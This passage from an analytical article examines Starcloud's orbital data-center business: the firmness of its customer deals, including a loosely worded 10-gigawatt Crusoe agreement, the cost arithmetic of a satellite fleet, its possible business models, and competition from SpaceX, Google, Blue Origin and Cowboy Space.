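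Starcloud-3 would make the problem worse. One satellite with 72 chips could do the work of nine Starcloud-2s, so a handful might satisfy the whole edge market. Edge processing can keep a company of 25 people in business for a few years and pay for useful flight experience, but it cannot support a factory that builds 100 satellites a week.

### What customers have agreed to

| Customer | What the deal covers | How firm it appears |
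|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Running its cloud service on Starcloud-2 | Announced by Crusoe, price undisclosed |
| Crusoe | Up to 10 gigawatts from the early 2030s | Described by Johnston, terms unpublished |
| US military and other agencies | Processing on Starcloud-1 and Starcloud-2 | Signed, according to Johnston, with no sums given |
| Earth-observation companies | Processing their satellites' data | Committed, according to Johnston, with no sums given |
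| Amazon's cloud business | A server blade aboard Starcloud-2 | Hardware on the payload list, payment undisclosed |
| Large cloud companies | Buying energy in orbit | Still under negotiation in March 2026 |

In March, Johnston said Starcloud's main committed contracts were for other spacecraft, especially Earth-observation and military satellites, The American Bazaar reported. He said the company was also working on "binding energy offtake agreements" with hyperscalers, which it would announce in the coming months. Such agreements commit a customer to buy what a project will produce, often before the project is built. The Next Web mentioned no such agreement when it covered the August funding round.

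Crusoe has a smaller deal with Starcloud. In October 2025, it announced that it would run its cloud platform in a dedicated module on a Starcloud satellite due to launch in late 2026, and would offer "limited GPU capacity" from space by early 2027 (Crusoe, 2025). That satellite, Starcloud-2, is now due to launch sometime in 2027, so Crusoe will probably miss its early-2027 target. The deal gives both companies a demonstration, but one eight-kilowatt satellite adds very little capacity to a cloud business.

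### The 10-gigawatt agreement

The larger deal, with Crusoe, would be one of the biggest energy purchases in the AI industry. Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025 that Crusoe would take 10 gigawatts for five years from 2032, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to $13.1 billion (10 million kilowatts × 43,800 hours × $0.03). But Johnston and Starcloud have described the deal in several ways.

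| When | Description | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "The contract" | GeekWire |
| December 2025 | An agreement for "up to 10 gigawatts" | MCJ |
| February 2026 | Apparently part of $13.1 billion in letters of interest | Starcloud's FCC application |
| Early 2026 | Apparently "one of our LOIs" | Sequoia Capital |
| Spring 2026 | "An enormous agreement" that Starcloud had signed | SpaceNews |

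Johnston told Sequoia Capital, without naming Crusoe, that Starcloud had signed for 3 cents in one of its LOIs (letters of intent or of interest). That price matches the Crusoe deal. The total in the FCC application also matches the deal to the nearest $100 million, so Crusoe's letter probably accounts for all or nearly all of it. Johnston later said Starcloud had signed the deal, but this doesn't settle whether it is binding, because companies sign letters of intent as well as contracts.

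Crusoe said in its own announcement that the two companies had "aligned to power larger data centers in space" as computing there grows. It gave no quantity, price or date. Neither company appears to have published the terms. A binding contract would normally set a minimum purchase and specify what each side owes if Starcloud delivers late or Crusoe backs out. "Up to 10 gigawatts" is only a maximum, so it doesn't commit Crusoe to buying any amount.

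The deal is therefore best read as a statement of interest at an attractive price. Crusoe has good reason to make one. It built its business by putting computers next to unusual sources of energy, such as natural gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off. Crusoe would get power for less than half of the 8 cents that Johnston gives for power on the ground if Starcloud can deliver it at 3 cents, and would lose very little if Starcloud can't, provided the agreement is as loose as it appears.

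### What 10 gigawatts would take

Supplying 10 gigawatts would take 50,000 Starcloud-3 satellites, 57 percent of the number in the FCC application, and 1,000 Starship launches carrying 50 satellites each. Each satellite lasts five years, so Starcloud's factory could sustain only about half that fleet at its planned rate of 100 satellites a week. To have all 50,000 in orbit by the start of 2032, Starcloud would have to build and launch about 320 a week from January 2029. The first of them would reach the end of their lives in 2034, when Crusoe would still be buying.

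The gap between cost and revenue is a bigger problem. At Starcloud's targets of $1 million to build each satellite and $1.5 million to launch it, the fleet would cost $125 billion, but Crusoe would pay $13.1 billion, or $262,800 per satellite. To break even, Starcloud would have to build and launch each three-ton satellite for a total of $88 per kilogram, less than a fifth of what Johnston hopes to pay for the launch alone.

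Johnston nevertheless told MCJ that 3 cents would "very easily" cover designing, building and launching the satellites. He also did not correct the host, who described the price as covering everything, including launch and maintenance. Crusoe might still pay a separate rent for the satellite itself, which would make the deal far more sensible.

Crusoe would also have to pay for the chips. At van Berkel's figure of $12–20 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts of computing hardware would cost $120–200 billion. Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity* reports that Crusoe has contracted a total of nearly 5 gigawatts on the ground and raised $1.375 billion at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Crusoe could not buy that much hardware for orbit without commitments from its own customers, which include Oracle and Microsoft, and its interest in orbit is not evidence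 that they are interested too.

### Renting out the satellite or selling the computing

Johnston compares Starcloud's preferred business to Equinix, which rents out space, power and cooling in data centers where customers run their own machines. He compares the alternative to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which owns the machines and sells time on them. He told Sequoia Capital that AWS has spent 20 years building its software and that Starcloud does not want to rebuild it. Starcloud is skilled at making satellites that shed heat and protect chips from radiation.

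The two models would put very different amounts of money at risk. The table compares them for one Starcloud-3 over five years, assuming that it launches at $500 per kilogram, carries 100 chips and is never idle.

| | Renting out power and cooling | Selling computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the chips | The customer | Starcloud |
| Starcloud's initial cost | $2.5 million | Up to $8.9 million |
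| Price | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour | $2.37 per chip-hour |
| Starcloud's income | $262,800 | $10.4 million |
| Who loses the chips if the satellite fails | The customer | Starcloud |

Selling computing brings in about 40 times as much and could, in principle, pay back the purchase price, but interest, failures and idle hours would probably use up the difference. Renting out the satellite needs much less capital, but only makes sense at a much higher price than Crusoe's. Starcloud would have to charge about $208 per kilowatt per month to recover its $2.5 million before interest, and at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour it would get $22.

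Johnston thinks the rental model could have higher margins, and it could if Starcloud charged for the building that customers no longer need as well as the electricity. He also told McKinsey that customers would stay with Starcloud because switching suppliers could interrupt their business. That argument is stronger for cloud services than for satellite rentals. A rental customer can't take its chips out of orbit, but it will have to buy a full new set after about five years and could easily put them somewhere else.

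The hosted payloads on Starcloud-2 are an early version of the rental model, and they show that some companies will pay to fly their own hardware. But those companies may mostly want test results from orbit, and paying for one experiment is a much smaller commitment than entrusting a supplier with thousands of chips that nobody can repair.

### A supplier that is also a rival

SpaceX, which provides Starcloud's launches and laser terminals, plans to reach "significant scale" with its own Vera Rubin systems in orbit in 2028, according to an August post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Groks agentic workloads*. If it keeps to that schedule, SpaceX will be expanding its service before Starcloud flies a full-size satellite.

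SpaceX could have a large cost advantage. It would spend $555,000 to put three tons in orbit at its best-case Starship cost of $185 per kilogram, while Starcloud would pay $1.5 million at the price Johnston hopes for. The $945,000 difference is nearly as much as Starcloud wants to spend on building the satellite.

SpaceX is also strong in Starcloud's first market. Two days after SpaceX won the data-network contract, the Space Force chose it for nearly $4.2 billion of initial work on satellites that track moving aircraft, Wolfe reported. SpaceX will therefore collect some, and carry much, of the military data that Starcloud would like to process. It could add chips to its own network and offer the processing as an extra.

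Johnston expects SpaceX to remain a good partner. He told Sequoia Capital that SpaceX already launches satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which compete directly with Starlink, and that Starcloud would not exist without SpaceX's rideshare program. SpaceX also has a financial reason to help, since 60 percent of the target cost of each Starcloud-3 would go to SpaceX for the launch. But SpaceX sold OneWeb and Amazon their launches on Falcon 9, before it had data-center satellites of its own to launch. It could seriously harm Starcloud just by raising the launch price or delaying the launch, even if it didn't refuse to launch the satellites.

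### Google, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space

Google is paying the satellite company Planet Labs to fly a demonstration in 2027. Johnston told GeekWire he understood that the demonstration would be less powerful than the satellite Starcloud already had in orbit, and he takes the outsourcing as a sign that Google is not moving aggressively. Outsourcing may just be a cheap way to test the design before spending more. Google has the money to wait for Starship and build its own satellites afterward, while Starcloud needs outside money to get that far. Google's cloud business is also one of Starcloud's partners, so Google can follow Starcloud's progress while developing a competing system.

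Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has its own orbital data-center program, Project Sunrise. Of these rivals, only Blue Origin and SpaceX already have a large rocket, though Blue Origin's was out of service after an explosion. Johnston considers Amazon, which Bezos founded, the only hyperscaler with a ready-made partner in space. This makes Amazon a less likely long-term customer for Starcloud, despite its server blade on Starcloud-2.

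Starcloud's competitor Cowboy Space raised $275 million to build its own rockets. If it succeeds, it won't depend on a competitor for launches. But Johnston estimates that developing a reusable upper stage takes five to ten years, and Cowboy Space also has to design the satellites. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, over 50 times what Cowboy Space raised. Starcloud's choice is more likely to get a full-size satellite into orbit this decade, even though it leaves the company exposed to SpaceX's decisions.

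Starcloud can't count on better access to chips than its smaller rivals, either. Nvidia is also working with Axiom Space, Kepler Communications and Sophia Space, Via Satellite reported. Starcloud's main advantage over them is its experience of running an H100 in orbit, and that advantage will shrink as others launch.

### Would hyperscalers pay to avoid SpaceX?

Johnston expects that once Starship flies often, cloud companies will realize they can't grow as fast as a competitor with computing in orbit. He told Sequoia Capital that these companies would then have three options: buy capacity from SpaceX, build their own satellites, or work with whichever other company is furthest ahead. He thinks OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft are unlikely to buy from Elon Musk. In SpaceNews' *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status*, he predicted that SpaceX would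 mainly serve xAI, the AI company it bought in February 2026, and the carmaker Tesla.

A company that competes with Musk's xAI might want a supplier other than SpaceX, so that it doesn't have to depend on a rival for computing or reveal how much it needs. Large buyers also like a second supplier so they can bargain over price. Starcloud could do well with a small share of a very large market, even if SpaceX were always cheaper.

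But Amazon, Johnston's own example, buys launches from SpaceX for satellites that compete with Starlink, so a hyperscaler will pay Musk when he has something it needs. And a customer that paid extra to have Starcloud as a second supplier would still depend on SpaceX to launch the satellites and their replacements, and probably for the laser network.

### Doubts about demand

Masayoshi Son, founder of the technology investor SoftBank, dismissed space data centers in June as a bet on the AI race rather than a business, The Next Web reported. He isn't neutral, because SoftBank has invested heavily in data centers on the ground.

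Johnston told MCJ that orbital data centers would probably not replace existing ones, so Starcloud depends on demand for AI computing continuing to grow. If that growth slowed sharply, he said, the company would be "not super useful". He said a tenfold fall in the price of energy on Earth would also make it unviable, though he considers that unlikely.

His forecasts of demand are hard to reconcile. In the same interview, he predicted that within ten years most new data centers would be in space, but that they would make up perhaps less than 1 percent of the total. He also predicted production of at least tens of gigawatts a year within five years, but did not make clear whether he meant by Starcloud or by the industry. Just one year's production of 10 gigawatts would exceed 1 percent of the total unless the world's data centers had grown to more than 1,000 gigawatts, over 20 times their average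 power use in 2024.

Even strong growth in AI would not guarantee Starcloud customers. Johnston told SpaceNews that there is "no shortage of hyperscalers" that want energy and infrastructure at a competitive price. He is probably right, but Crusoe is interested in electricity at 3 cents, about a tenth of what Starcloud-3 would have to charge to recover its costs at a launch price of $500 per kilogram. Starcloud has not yet announced a customer willing to pay enough to cover those costs.
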